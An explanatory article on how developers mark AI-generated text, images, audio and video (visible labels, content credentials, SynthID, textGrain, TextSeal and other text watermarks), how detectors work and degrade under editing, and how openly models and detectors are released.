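# Watermarking AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and why developers release or hold back generative models

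## Ways of marking AI content and degrees of releasing a model

People often cannot tell text, images, speech, music and video made by generative AI models from human work, so developers attach signals that let a person or a program recognise AI output later. The best known signal is the watermark, which is part of the content itself. People cannot see or hear it, but a suitable program can read it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced an image watermark called SynthID in 2023. Google DeepMind (2024) then extended it to text from the Gemini chatbot and to video. By 2025 SynthID had marked more than 10 billion items, according to *SynthID Detector*, Google's launch post that year for a checking tool. Anthropic and OpenAI announced watermarks for text in 2026, the year in which the European Union's AI Act began to require machine-readable marks on AI output.

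A developer can keep a model private, share it with a few chosen users, sell access to it or publish it for download. It has the same choices for its marking tools and the programs that detect the marks. These choices affect marking because a mark is useful only to people who can check for it, and a developer loses control over marking once anyone can run its model on their own computer.

### How a model produces text, pictures and sound

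A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As the software developer Sean Goedecke explains, at each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A text watermark replaces the random number normally used to choose each word with one that depends on a secret key and the last few words. It therefore needs entropy, which measures how open the choice of the next word is. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that describes the weather as cold and something else. Entropy is high there because "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, though "sugary" is very unlikely, and a random number settles the choice between the first two. After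 "2 + 2 =", entropy is close to zero because there is only one sensible continuation, so the random number has almost no effect.

Most image, audio and video models work in one of two ways. A diffusion model starts from random noise, and a neural network removes a little of it at each step, guided by the user's request, until a picture or sound is left. Other models predict tokens much as a language model does, except that each token stands for a patch of picture or a slice of sound, and a decoder turns the sequence into pixels or a sound wave. Both kinds of model produce output with a lot of room for a hidden signal. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels holds three million colour values, and a program can shift them slightly without anyone noticing. Text has much less room, because a paragraph of 150 words has only about 200 tokens, and the model has no real choice about many of them.

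### Five ways to recognise AI output

The simplest way to mark AI content is with a visible label, such as a logo in the corner of a video or a line under an article. OpenAI has put visible marks on clips from its video model Sora, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). ChatGPT will add a visible mark to an image if the user requests one, according to OpenAI's help page. People can read a label without special software, but they can also crop it out.

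Content credentials are signed information that a program attaches to a file to record how the file was made. AI companies, cameras and photo editors use the standard, which comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The program that makes a picture first writes statements, called assertions, about when the picture was made, with which tool, and whether AI made it. The program also computes a hash of the picture, a short number that changes if even one pixel does. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the program then wraps the assertions into a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a secret number that stands for the signer. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which is usually stored inside the file.

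Whoever receives the picture can run a program that recomputes its hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and verifies the signature with the signer's public key. If someone has altered the picture or the statements, at least one of these checks fails. The program also checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

Passing this test means that the record is intact and that a known party signed it. C2PA says the test does not establish whether the record is true, and a properly signed photograph can still show a staged scene. The record may also have gaps. If someone crops a picture in software that does not support the standard, the crop is not recorded, and the next signature from a compatible program implicitly attests to the change. Credentials are also easy to remove. C2PA's remedy is the "durable" credential, which stores a copy of the manifest online and uses a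 hidden watermark or a fingerprint to find it. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials begins with "Maybe."

A hidden watermark needs no attached record because the marking program changes the content itself, such as the pixels of an image, the sound wave of a recording or the choice of words in a text. The key is the secret number that fixes the watermark's pattern. The detector is the program that uses the key to test whether content carries that watermark. Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from another company's model, even if that company also uses watermarks, because the key is different and the method may be too.

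A detector's accuracy is described by its false positive rate, the share of unmarked items it wrongly reports as marked, and its detection rate, the share of marked items it finds. For textGrain, OpenAI's text watermark, Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New* gives a false positive rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of about 80 percent on passages of 200 tokens. At these rates, the detector wrongly flags about 10 of every 1,000 unmarked passages and misses about 200 of every 1,000 marked passages of that length. A stricter threshold would flag fewer unmarked passages but miss more marked ones. At least for text, looking for a mark instead of analysing style does not eliminate false positives, although Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* suggests that it should.

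A provider can keep a searchable log of everything its models produce instead of marking the content. Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, calls this method reliable and "brutal for privacy", since the company has to store every answer it gives. It could store fingerprints in place of full outputs. A fingerprint is a compact summary that, unlike a hash, changes only a little when the content changes a little. Outsiders can use such a log only if the provider lets them.

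The last method, the classifier, is a program that guesses from style or artefacts whether content is AI-made. Pangram, for instance, sells one for text. Anthropic mentions frequent use of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and of the word "quietly" among the habits that can give a model away. A classifier needs nothing from the model's developer, so it is the only one of the five methods that can be applied to output nobody labelled, signed, marked or logged. However, Hamamoto notes that classifiers are biased against people who write English as a second language and get weaker as models improve.

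### What survives copying, a screenshot and an edit

An image from ChatGPT normally comes with content credentials, which are a record attached to the file, and a SynthID watermark, which is in the pixels. Copying the file preserves both, but uploading it to a website may strip the credentials. A screenshot loses the credentials because it creates a new file from what is on the screen, but it keeps the watermark. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) lists screenshots, cropping, compression and filters among the things that Google DeepMind built the watermark to withstand. A screenshot also keeps a visible label, unless it leaves out that part of the image.

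Edits affect each method differently. A compatible editor adds an entry to the credentials, while other editors either remove them or leave a hash that no longer matches the image. OpenAI acknowledges that cropping, noise, compression and format conversion can also degrade the watermark. A fingerprint search still works after light changes but fails after heavy ones, and a classifier can use only the pixels that remain.

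When a user pastes a 300-word paragraph written by Claude, Anthropic's model, into an email, the text has no credentials, because those are attached to files. The watermark is in the words, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* confirms that it survives copying and pasting. It also survives a screenshot, because retyping the text or running text-recognition software on the image reproduces the same words in the same order. The text would still match a provider's log.

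Editing can make a text watermark harder to detect. Anthropic warns that the mark may be undetectable after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation, or when the passage is very short. According to OpenAI figures for textGrain reported by Desmarais, replacing 10 percent of the words in passages of 400 tokens (about 300 words) with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing up to 25 percent cut it to 17 percent. An image must be altered much more heavily to have the same effect on its watermark.

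Because these marks survive unevenly, OpenAI and Anthropic use two kinds of signal. For images, OpenAI reasons that credentials carry detail and the watermark still gives a signal once they are gone. Since signals can be lost, a missing one proves little, and OpenAI's checking tool gives no firm result when it finds none.

### Degrees of release

In the most closed form of release, a developer leaves a model unpublished and uses it, if at all, inside the company. A developer may also publish a paper, samples or test results but withhold the model itself. Some give access only to chosen users, such as outside testers, business partners or approved researchers. Most commercial models are available to almost anyone through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model, while the model stays on the developer's computers. In the most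 open form, called open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Some developers move from closed to open in steps and watch for harm as they go, which is called staged release. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months.

Developers lose control over a model as they release it more openly. If they offer it only through an app or an API, they can refuse requests, close accounts, withdraw the model and watermark every answer. They can do none of this for a copy that someone has already downloaded. The software that draws each token applies the kind of text watermark described above, and anyone running an open-weight model can choose software that leaves it out.

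Developers can release marking tools and detectors by the same degrees as the models they serve, though often at a different pace. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that it had a text watermark but did not ship it. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the company had put marks for images and sound first. Google tested its detector with journalists and media professionals in 2025, and Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a version for general use on 7 October 2026. Anthropic's text detector is still in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, fact-checkers, researchers and some others. OpenAI likewise starts with "approved researchers and expert organizations", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, although it plans to publish the textGrain technology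 as open source.

Publishing a watermark's code does not by itself let the public check content for that watermark. Google has released the software for its text watermark, but its staff explained in a developer forum thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, that the released detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys. Google offers no public detector for text from Gemini itself.

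### Who marks what today

That thread also shows how hard it can be to find out whether a company watermarks its output. The developer of a small European game, who needed the answer for legal reasons, asked whether text from the Gemini API carries a watermark. A Google employee said it did not, then later corrected the answer and said it does. In *Google SynthID*, Google DeepMind invites anyone to check images, video and audio for watermarks, including content from partners such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao as well as its own.

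Anthropic marks text worldwide, including text that customers obtain through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings for random token selection. Anthropic's public tool, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads credentials on files but does not check text. OpenAI marks text more selectively. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, describes a phased approach in which the mark is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the European Union, and API customers elsewhere can opt in.

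Apple adopted SynthID for images with iOS 27.2 in October 2026. Infobae's *El iPhone empezó a marcar con una huella invisible de Google* (2026) reports that in tests by the website MacRumors, larger corrections with Apple's Clean Up tool were marked but small ones were not. Meta uses content credentials and an image watermark, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation*. Meta's web detector sometimes missed the company's own marks in a Reuters test, according to Engadget. Hamamoto found no documentation of a text watermark for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

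| Developer | Text | Images | Audio and video | Who can check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, in the Gemini app and API | SynthID | SynthID | Anyone, except for text | Own pages and staff |
| OpenAI | textGrain, default only in the EU | Content credentials and SynthID | Audio: SynthID. Sora video: content credentials and visible mark | Anyone for images and audio; approved researchers for text | Own pages; press for text details |
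| Anthropic | Watermark based on SynthID's text method, worldwide | Content credentials on supported files | None listed | Anyone for files; eligible organisations for text | Own pages |
| Apple | None reported | SynthID, except on some small edits | None reported | Anyone, through Google's detector | Press, citing Apple's support page |
| Meta | Unclear | Content credentials and a watermark | Unclear | Anyone, through Meta's web tool | Press |
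| Microsoft | Unclear | Watermark on AI media, details unclear | Unclear | No consumer tool | Press |
| NVIDIA, Kakao | Unclear | SynthID, media not specified | SynthID, media not specified | Anyone, through Google's detector | Google's page |

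## How a watermark is hidden in word choices

A text watermark replaces the ordinary randomness in choosing tokens with numbers from a pseudo-random function. The function takes the secret key and the last few tokens, called the window, and returns numbers for the candidate tokens. The same inputs always produce the same numbers, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key. Over many tokens, choices made with these numbers leave a pattern that would be very unlikely to arise otherwise, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains. A detector with the key recomputes the numbers from the finished text and tests whether the tokens agree with them more often than expected by chance. It doesn't need the prompt or the model, because the text contains the window.

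The designs differ in the rule that turns the numbers into a word, as a small example can show. Xiang Li, a co-author of the technical report on OpenAI's textGrain, suggested to Desmarais the words "today the weather is", after which a model might choose between "warm" and "cool". Suppose "warm" has a probability of 0.6 and "cool" has 0.4 after the software has applied its usual settings and dropped the least likely tokens.

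### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a rule that changes the probabilities directly. Before each token, the software uses the key and the previous token to shuffle the vocabulary, and it labels a fixed share γ of the tokens green and the rest red. It then adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token. Raw scores become probabilities through an exponential function, so the addition multiplies the weight of each green token by e^δ:

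new p(w) = p(w) · e^(δ·g(w)) / Σ p(v) · e^(δ·g(v))

Here g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With δ = 2, each green token gets about 7.4 times its original weight. If "cool" is green and "warm" is red, the chance of "cool" rises from 40 to 83 percent. If the colours are swapped, the chance of "warm" rises from 60 to 92 percent. If both words have the same colour, their chances stay the same.

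The detector only has to count. In T tokens of unmarked text, about γT are green by luck, so the detector computes how far the actual count G lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(T·γ·(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, 100 unmarked tokens contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 5. A hundred marked choices between "warm" and "cool" would contain about 69 green ones, which is 3.7 standard deviations more than expected in unmarked text.

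The constant δ is a compromise that favors green tokens without forbidding red ones. A stricter rule that forbade red tokens would produce nonsense whenever the only sensible word was red. With δ = 2, a word that has a probability of 99.9 percent still has 99.3 percent when it is red and every alternative is green. The drawback is that low-entropy text, in which each next word is highly predictable, carries almost no watermark signal.

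The method also makes the model choose less likely words more often. Averaged over all possible shuffles, with half the list green, the chance of "warm" falls from 60 percent to 57, because the less likely word gains more from being green than the likelier word does. A rare word such as "nubilous", if the settings have not already removed it, becomes about seven times as likely when it is green and the obvious words are red.

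### The Gumbel-max rule

A year earlier the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, had sketched a rule without this side effect. Claude's watermark and Google's SynthID-Text both descend from it, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* (2026). The rule leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the dice. The key, the window and the candidate token together give each candidate a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

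r^(1/p)

If "warm" receives r = 0.3 and "cool" receives r = 0.7, their scores are 0.3^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.13 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The model picks "cool" because its score is higher, even though "warm" was more likely.

With other random numbers "warm" could have won, and its chance of winning is exactly 60 percent. A token with probability p has the value r^(1/p), which is below x whenever r is below x^p. Since r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability x^p. The value for "warm" is therefore below x with probability x^0.6, while the value for "cool" has a density of 0.4 · x^(−0.6) at x. Multiplying this probability by this density gives 0.4 at every x, because the powers of x cancel, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives "cool" a 40 percent chance of winning. The powers cancel for any number of candidates because the probabilities sum to one.

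*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta, describes the same rule as a race. Each candidate word runs a lane of length −ln r at speed p, and the first to finish becomes the next word. "Warm" takes 1.20 / 0.6 = 2.0 units of time and "cool" takes 0.36 / 0.4 = 0.9.

For each token in a text, the detector recomputes r and adds up

−ln(1 − r)

This score is large when r is close to 1. The word "cool" contributes 1.20 here, and "warm" would have contributed 0.36. In unmarked text, the writer chose the words without regard to r, so the scores average 1 per token, with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high r. When two tokens are equally likely, the one with the larger r is chosen, and its score averages 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. With ten equally likely tokens, the average is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9.

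A hundred even choices between two tokens therefore give a total of about 150. Unmarked text averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so the gap is five standard deviations. The 60/40 choice gives about 149 per hundred, a stronger signal than the green list achieved on the same example with δ = 2, while a 95/5 choice gives only about 116. A forced token averages 1, like any unmarked token, so it adds noise to the sum without widening the gap. For this reason, an optional test in Meta's TextSeal gives less weight to tokens that a second language model can easily predict.

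### What "distortion-free" means

Sander and colleagues, like most of the field, call a watermark distortion-free when it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over keys. The exact definition comes in two strengths. Write P(v | x) for the probability that the model gives token v after the text x, and P_K(v | x) for the probability of v once the watermark with key K is running. The watermark is single-token distortion-free if, for every x and every v,

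average of P_K(v | x) over all keys K = P(v | x)

A watermark is single-sequence distortion-free if the same holds for the probability of every complete answer. The green list fails the weaker test because it changed a probability of 60 percent to 57 percent. Gumbel-max passes the weaker test but can fail the stronger one.

Repeated windows cause the trouble. If the same few tokens occur twice in an answer, the pseudo-random function produces the same numbers both times. In a weather diary that repeats the phrase "today the weather is", a watermarked model would tend to choose the same adjective each time, while an unmarked model would vary it. Repeats are common in long output. In reasoning traces of up to 2,048 tokens, Sander and colleagues found that 16 percent of positions repeated an earlier window when the model explained everyday questions, and 34 percent when it solved programming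 problems. SynthID-Text uses ordinary randomness when a window recurs, which restores the stronger property. Detectors also score each pair of window and token only once, so a repeated phrase does not count as new evidence.

Even the stronger definition describes an average over keys, but a company runs its service with one key or a few. This hardly matters across many different windows, because the numbers vary from window to window much as they would from key to key, and "warm" comes up about 60 percent of the time overall. Within a single window, however, the numbers are fixed at 0.3 and 0.7, so the method picks "cool" every time.

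With plain Gumbel-max, a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The first window is the same each time, so the first token is too, which makes the second window the same, and so on to the end of the answer. A user who asks the model to try again gets identical text. Anthropic compares watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen digit, instead of rolling a die. With plain Gumbel-max, every game with the same opening position would start at the same digit and run the same way.

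Cryptographers have a stricter standard, undetectability, that rules this out. A watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked output from unmarked output, even after many queries. Gumbel-max with a fixed key fails this standard as soon as someone sends an open-ended prompt twice. Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, study watermarks that provably meet it.

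### Restoring variety

A key that decides every word choice gives the strongest possible signal, but the answers never vary. Leaving more to chance lets them vary but weakens the signal, which disappears when the key decides nothing. Entropy, H = −Σ p · log₂ p, measures how much randomness the designer can divide between the key and chance. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss, 0.97 bits for the choice between "warm" and "cool" and 0 for a forced token. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can gain more evidence per token than the entropy that its key removes. The three designs below all remove part of the entropy and leave the rest to chance, but they divide it differently.

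**SynthID-Text**, which Google DeepMind's Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, uses a knockout tournament. The software first draws several candidate tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. The key and the window determine whether each token gets a 0 or a 1 in each round. Candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles a tie.

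For example, a two-round tournament might have four entrants: "warm", "cool", "warm" and "warm". In the first round, the key gives "warm" a 0 and "cool" a 1, so "cool" wins the first pair. Both entrants in the second pair are "warm", so "warm" goes through. In the second round, the key gives "warm" a 1 and "cool" a 0, so "warm" wins and the software writes it.

A tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion entrants. The software can calculate the effect of each round on the probabilities instead:

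new p(v) = p(v) · (1 + g(v) − S)

Here g(v) is the token's 0 or 1 in that round, and S is the total probability of all tokens that have a 1. If only "cool" has a 1, its chance rises to 0.4 × (2 − 0.4) = 64 percent, leaving 36 percent for "warm". If only "warm" has a 1, its chance rises to 84 percent. If both words have the same number, "warm" stays at 60 percent. These four cases are equally likely, so the average chance of "warm" is still exactly 60 percent. The next round starts from the new probabilities. The basic detector averages the 0s and 1s of the tokens in the text over all rounds, and the result for unmarked text is near one half.

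More rounds make the watermark's signal stronger but word choice less varied. After one round, two answers to the same prompt would have different words at this point 42 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without a watermark. After five rounds the figure is 27 percent, and after 30 it is about 3 percent.

**TextSeal**, Meta's design, keeps the Gumbel-max rule but uses two keys. For each token, the software randomly picks which key supplies the numbers, with odds that Meta can set. One key might lead to "cool" where the other would lead to "warm", so the same prompt can produce different answers, and the differences multiply as the windows diverge. The detector can't tell from the finished text which key produced which token, so it has to average the scores from both, and half of what it averages is noise. If both keys are equally likely, the hundred even choices that scored five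 standard deviations above unmarked text now score only about 3.5 above it.

TextSeal2, the successor that Meta published later in 2026, removes this loss by mixing the keys before the choice. The software converts both keyed numbers for a token to values on a bell curve, called G₁ and G₂, and combines them into G = (G₁ + G₂)/√2. It then blends in fresh noise η:

r = Φ(ρ·G + √(1 − ρ²)·η)

The function Φ turns a bell-curve value back into a number between 0 and 1, which enters the Gumbel-max race as before. The setting ρ controls how much of the randomness comes from the key, from none at 0 to all at 1. A value of 0.81 removes about half of a token's entropy. The formula for blending in noise comes from another research project, AutoMark. When their outputs were equally varied, TextSeal2's detection rate on 100-token answers was 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's.

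The French company Mistral took a similar approach. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a watermark that combines Gumbel-max with several hidden sets of keys and can optionally use the same kind of blending.

**textGrain**, OpenAI's design, starts from a budget. The developer sets a fraction β, and the software lets the key use up no more than that share of each token's entropy. Li told Desmarais that entropy is "a kind of money" and that the method controls exactly how much of it the watermark spends. The steps, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set them out, are these:

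1. The key and the window sort the vocabulary into B blocks and fill a table with random numbers Z, one for each combination of a block and one of m columns. The software rescales them to a common average and spread, which gives the scores G.
2. The software computes a second table, π, which holds a probability for each combination. Each row of π must add up to the model's own probability for that block, and each column must add up to 1/m. Among all such tables, the software chooses the one with the largest total Σ π(b, j) · G(b, j) for which the link between column and block uses at most β · H of entropy.
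3. The key picks a column j. The software draws a block from that column with ordinary randomness, and then draws a token within the block in proportion to the model's probabilities.

The resulting chance of a token w in block b is

Q(w | j) = m · π(b, j) · p(w) / p(b)

Suppose there are only two columns, "warm" and "cool" are in separate blocks, and the key's numbers favour "cool" in the first column. With no budget, "cool" has a 40 percent chance in both columns. With β = 0.25, its chance becomes about 67 percent in the first column and 13 percent in the second. The two columns are equally likely, so the average is still 40 percent. For each token, the detector reconstructs the table and the column, looks up the number for the block of the word that appears, and converts it to a value Y between 0 and 1. It then adds up −ln(1 − Y) over the tokens. This is the same score used for Gumbel-max,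 and unmarked text again averages 1 per token.

The table applies each rule to the 60/40 choice. The last column gives the chance, averaged over all keys, that two answers to the same prompt have different words at this point when both are written under the same key or keys.

| Design | Average chance of "warm" | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 60% | 48% |
| Green list, half green, δ = 2 | 57% | 35% |
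| Gumbel-max | 60% | 0% |
| SynthID-Text, 5 rounds | 60% | 27% |
| SynthID-Text, 30 rounds | 60% | 3% |
| TextSeal, fair coin | 60% | 24% |
| textGrain, two columns, β = 0.25 | 60% | 33% |

These settings use different amounts of entropy, so the table does not rank the designs. A fair comparison holds variety fixed and measures which design leaves the most evidence. Sander and colleagues did this on three open-weight models without speculative decoding, a speed-up described below. TextSeal2 was ahead of textGrain on one model, level on the second and slightly behind on the third. They wrote their own version of textGrain because OpenAI had not published its code, so OpenAI's settings may perform differently.

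### What the budget costs

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, statisticians at the University of Pennsylvania, studied how detectable textGrain's signal is when the model is nearly certain of most words. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share ε still carries the mark after editing, and in which all words other than the most likely one have a combined probability of Δ. With Gumbel-max, the best possible detector works once n·ε²·Δ is large, whereas textGrain with a fixed number of columns requires n·ε²·Δ² to be large. If Δ is 0.01 and nobody has edited the text, the required length is on the order of 100 tokens for Gumbel-max and 10,000 for textGrain, up to constant factors that the theory doesn't specify.

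The gap is narrower in practice than those numbers imply, because Gumbel-max reaches its limit only with a more sophisticated detector than the simple sum of scores. With the simple sum, it has the same limit as textGrain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built a toy watermark that removes as much entropy as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain is not, so the entropy budget does not explain textGrain's weaker detectability. They trace it to the small number of columns. Adding columns helps, but the software must then solve a larger table for every token.

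That calculation also takes time. In Meta's version of textGrain, it took 1 to 3 milliseconds per token, or 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down form. It cannot run in advance because it needs the model's probabilities for that token. Anthropic reports that its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, barely affects speed and does not raise the price, because it produces no extra tokens.

Speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up language models, causes a more awkward problem. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once, keeps those that fit and replaces the first that does not. Choosing the replacement requires another random draw. Reusing the same keyed numbers for this draw distorts the text, because the small model already used them to choose the rejected token. Using a second key instead splits the watermark signal between the two keys. In Meta's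 tests, the last tokens of each round, usually replacements, made up 37 percent of the text.

TextSeal2 solves this by letting the race continue. When "cool" finished at time 0.9, "warm" had covered 0.53 of its lane of 1.20, with 0.67 left. In such races, the remaining distance behaves like a fresh random number, so a second race over the remaining distances can pick the replacement without distorting the text or abandoning the key. With this method, TextSeal2 detected 18 percentage points more of the 200-token answers than TextSeal and 22 more than textGrain. textGrain's own method for speculative decoding came close to TextSeal2 but accepted fewer drafts, so the model produced 5 percent fewer tokens per round.

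### Whether the mark harms the writing

In the largest test of text quality, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over nearly 20 million responses. It found no statistically significant difference. The size of the test makes a general drop in satisfaction unlikely, but only users who choose to click leave a rating, and these ratings are a crude measure of writing quality. The SynthID-Text paper also reports a controlled study in which people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports the same from internal tests of Claude's content, creativity and readability, but gives no figures.

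OpenAI tested whether textGrain makes its model less accurate and found little or no difference on benchmarks with the watermark on or off, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the two scores were 94.44 and 93.94 percent, a difference of one question. The standard error for a test of that length is about 1.7 percentage points at this level, so it would reveal a large loss of accuracy but miss a small one. It also checks only the final answer, so it would not detect clumsier explanations. Meta's researchers also found no change in accuracy on competition mathematics problems.

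The guarantee of no distortion applies to the formula, so it holds for a company's software only if the code matches the formula. Sander and colleagues therefore checked their software by comparing the tokens it produced with the probabilities the model had assigned. Text from TextSeal2 and the rival designs they tested was indistinguishable from unmarked text. A flawed variant, which ran the second race on the full lanes instead of the leftovers, failed the check.

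For *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, Goedecke had an open-weight model write three answers to each of ten questions, with one answer in each set watermarked using SynthID-Text. Visitors to a website tried to pick out the watermarked answers and could not. The quiz was informal, and readers who can't spot a watermarked answer might still find a whole watermarked book slightly worse, but the result is evidence against the idea that the watermark makes text sound noticeably wrong.

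Such tests do not fully answer the technology writer John Gruber's objection. In an August 2026 post, he calls Claude's watermark a "perversion of writing" and argues that no tool should "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to hide clues about where a text came from. According to Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, he met a lot of pushback, much of it about how to measure or even define quality.

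Goedecke replies that a watermark does not replace the model's better word with a worse one, because the model was already choosing at random. If it gives "overcast" an 80% chance and "grey" a 20% chance, it writes "grey" a fifth of the time with or without the watermark. Anthropic likewise says that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness and never pushes the model to a word it would not have considered.

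This reply is correct for a single answer from a distortion-free watermark. Averaged over the possible keys, every sentence is as likely to appear as it would be without the watermark, so the reader does not get worse sentences on average. Gruber is right about the green list, which does move the model towards less likely words to leave a stronger signal.

He also has a point about repeated use, where the claim that "only the source of randomness changes" is too strong. The odds average 80 to 20 across many keys or many different passages. At one window under one fixed key, they may be 95 to 5 or 40 to 60, and under plain Gumbel-max they are always 100 to 0. A novelist who requests an opening line with the same prompt in ten separate chats would therefore get lines from a narrower range than an unmarked model offers. The loss of variety would be modest with textGrain on a small budget and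 larger with 30 rounds of SynthID-Text, at least for choices as simple as "warm" or "cool".

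## What a text detector's answer proves

A text detector scores how well the words of a passage match the watermark key, and the company that runs it sets the minimum score that counts as a detection. Suppose a teacher has access to OpenAI's detector, and it finds the watermark in a student's essay. The result directly supports only the conclusion that the essay carries the watermark, and even that is sometimes wrong. It does not directly show that ChatGPT produced the words or that the student did not write the essay.

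The teacher must also rule out a chance match and a forged mark before concluding that ChatGPT produced the words. She must know what the student asked ChatGPT to do before concluding that the student did not write the essay. Anthropic concedes that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. OpenAI's mark likewise cannot show how much a person contributed, who owns the text or whether it is accurate, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex*.

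If the detector finds nothing, the teacher learns even less. The student may have written every word, used Claude, or used ChatGPT outside the EU, where its watermark is off by default.

### How much text the detector needs

textGrain's detection rate of about 80 percent on passages of 200 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, comes from answers to psychology questions in ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On passages of 400 tokens the rate was about 95 percent, as Desmarais reports. In mathematics the rates were "substantially lower", as Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, quotes the company. Cooking recipes are another weak spot, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*.

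Both effects follow from how the score adds up. In unmarked text of n tokens, the score averages n, with a standard deviation of √n. In marked text each token adds a small surplus s on average, so the total lies

s·n / √n = s·√n

standard deviations above the unmarked average. A false positive rate of 1 percent puts the threshold at about 2.3 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a detection rate of 80 percent means that marked passages of 200 tokens average about 3.2. It takes four times as much text to double that distance.

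The surplus depends on entropy. Tsur, Long and colleagues found in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* that more than 90 percent of a language model's next-token distributions give a single token a probability above one half. Most tokens therefore add little to the surplus, and most of it comes from the minority of places where the model has several plausible options. A mathematics answer has fewer of these than a psychology answer. If its surplus per token were half as large, the average score at 200 tokens would drop from 3.2 standard deviations to 1.6, and the detection rate would drop from 80 percent to about 23 percent. The passage would need 800 tokens to return to 80 percent.

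Detectors miss short watermarked passages mainly because the model has few places in them to choose between words. Xiang Li, a co-author of textGrain, described this to Desmarais as a "basic limitation" of text watermarks. A better rule for choosing words could help only a little. Sander and colleagues calculated from 5,169 real next-token distributions that TextSeal2 reaches on average 97 percent of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio for weak marks, which leaves a design like textGrain a few percent to gain.

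OpenAI's published percentages for length cover one kind of text. Outside researchers at Cornell University and the Kempelen Institute in Bratislava had just received access when Desmarais spoke to them. The Bratislava team plans to try other subjects, languages and lengths.

### What editing does to the mark

Synonym swaps in OpenAI's tests cut the detection rate from 92 percent to 66 when they affected a tenth of the words, and to 17 when they affected up to a quarter. Changing a tenth of the words removes more than a tenth of the signal because the key's numbers for each token depend on a window of preceding tokens. When an editor changes "warm" to "mild", the detector loses the evidence from "warm" and also computes numbers unrelated to those used in generation for every later token whose window contains "mild".

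If scores follow a bell curve, the three detection rates correspond to averages of roughly 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4 standard deviations, so the lighter edit removed about a quarter of the signal and the heavier one more than 60 percent. A window of two tokens would produce roughly this pattern. A position would keep its evidence only if its own word and the two before it were unchanged, which is true of 0.9³ = 73 percent of positions after the lighter edit and 0.75³ = 42 percent after the heavier one. With a window of four tokens, the lighter edit would leave only 59 percent. A shorter window survives editing better, but the same short sequences recur more often within a text, and detectors count each repeated sequence only once.

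Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain is harder to detect after editing than Gumbel-max. For some edited texts, a suitable test can still find a Gumbel-max mark, but no test can find a textGrain mark made with a fixed number of columns. Losing half the positions quadruples the length of text needed to detect either mark, so the lengths in the earlier example rise from about 100 tokens to 400 for Gumbel-max and from about 10,000 to 40,000 for textGrain.

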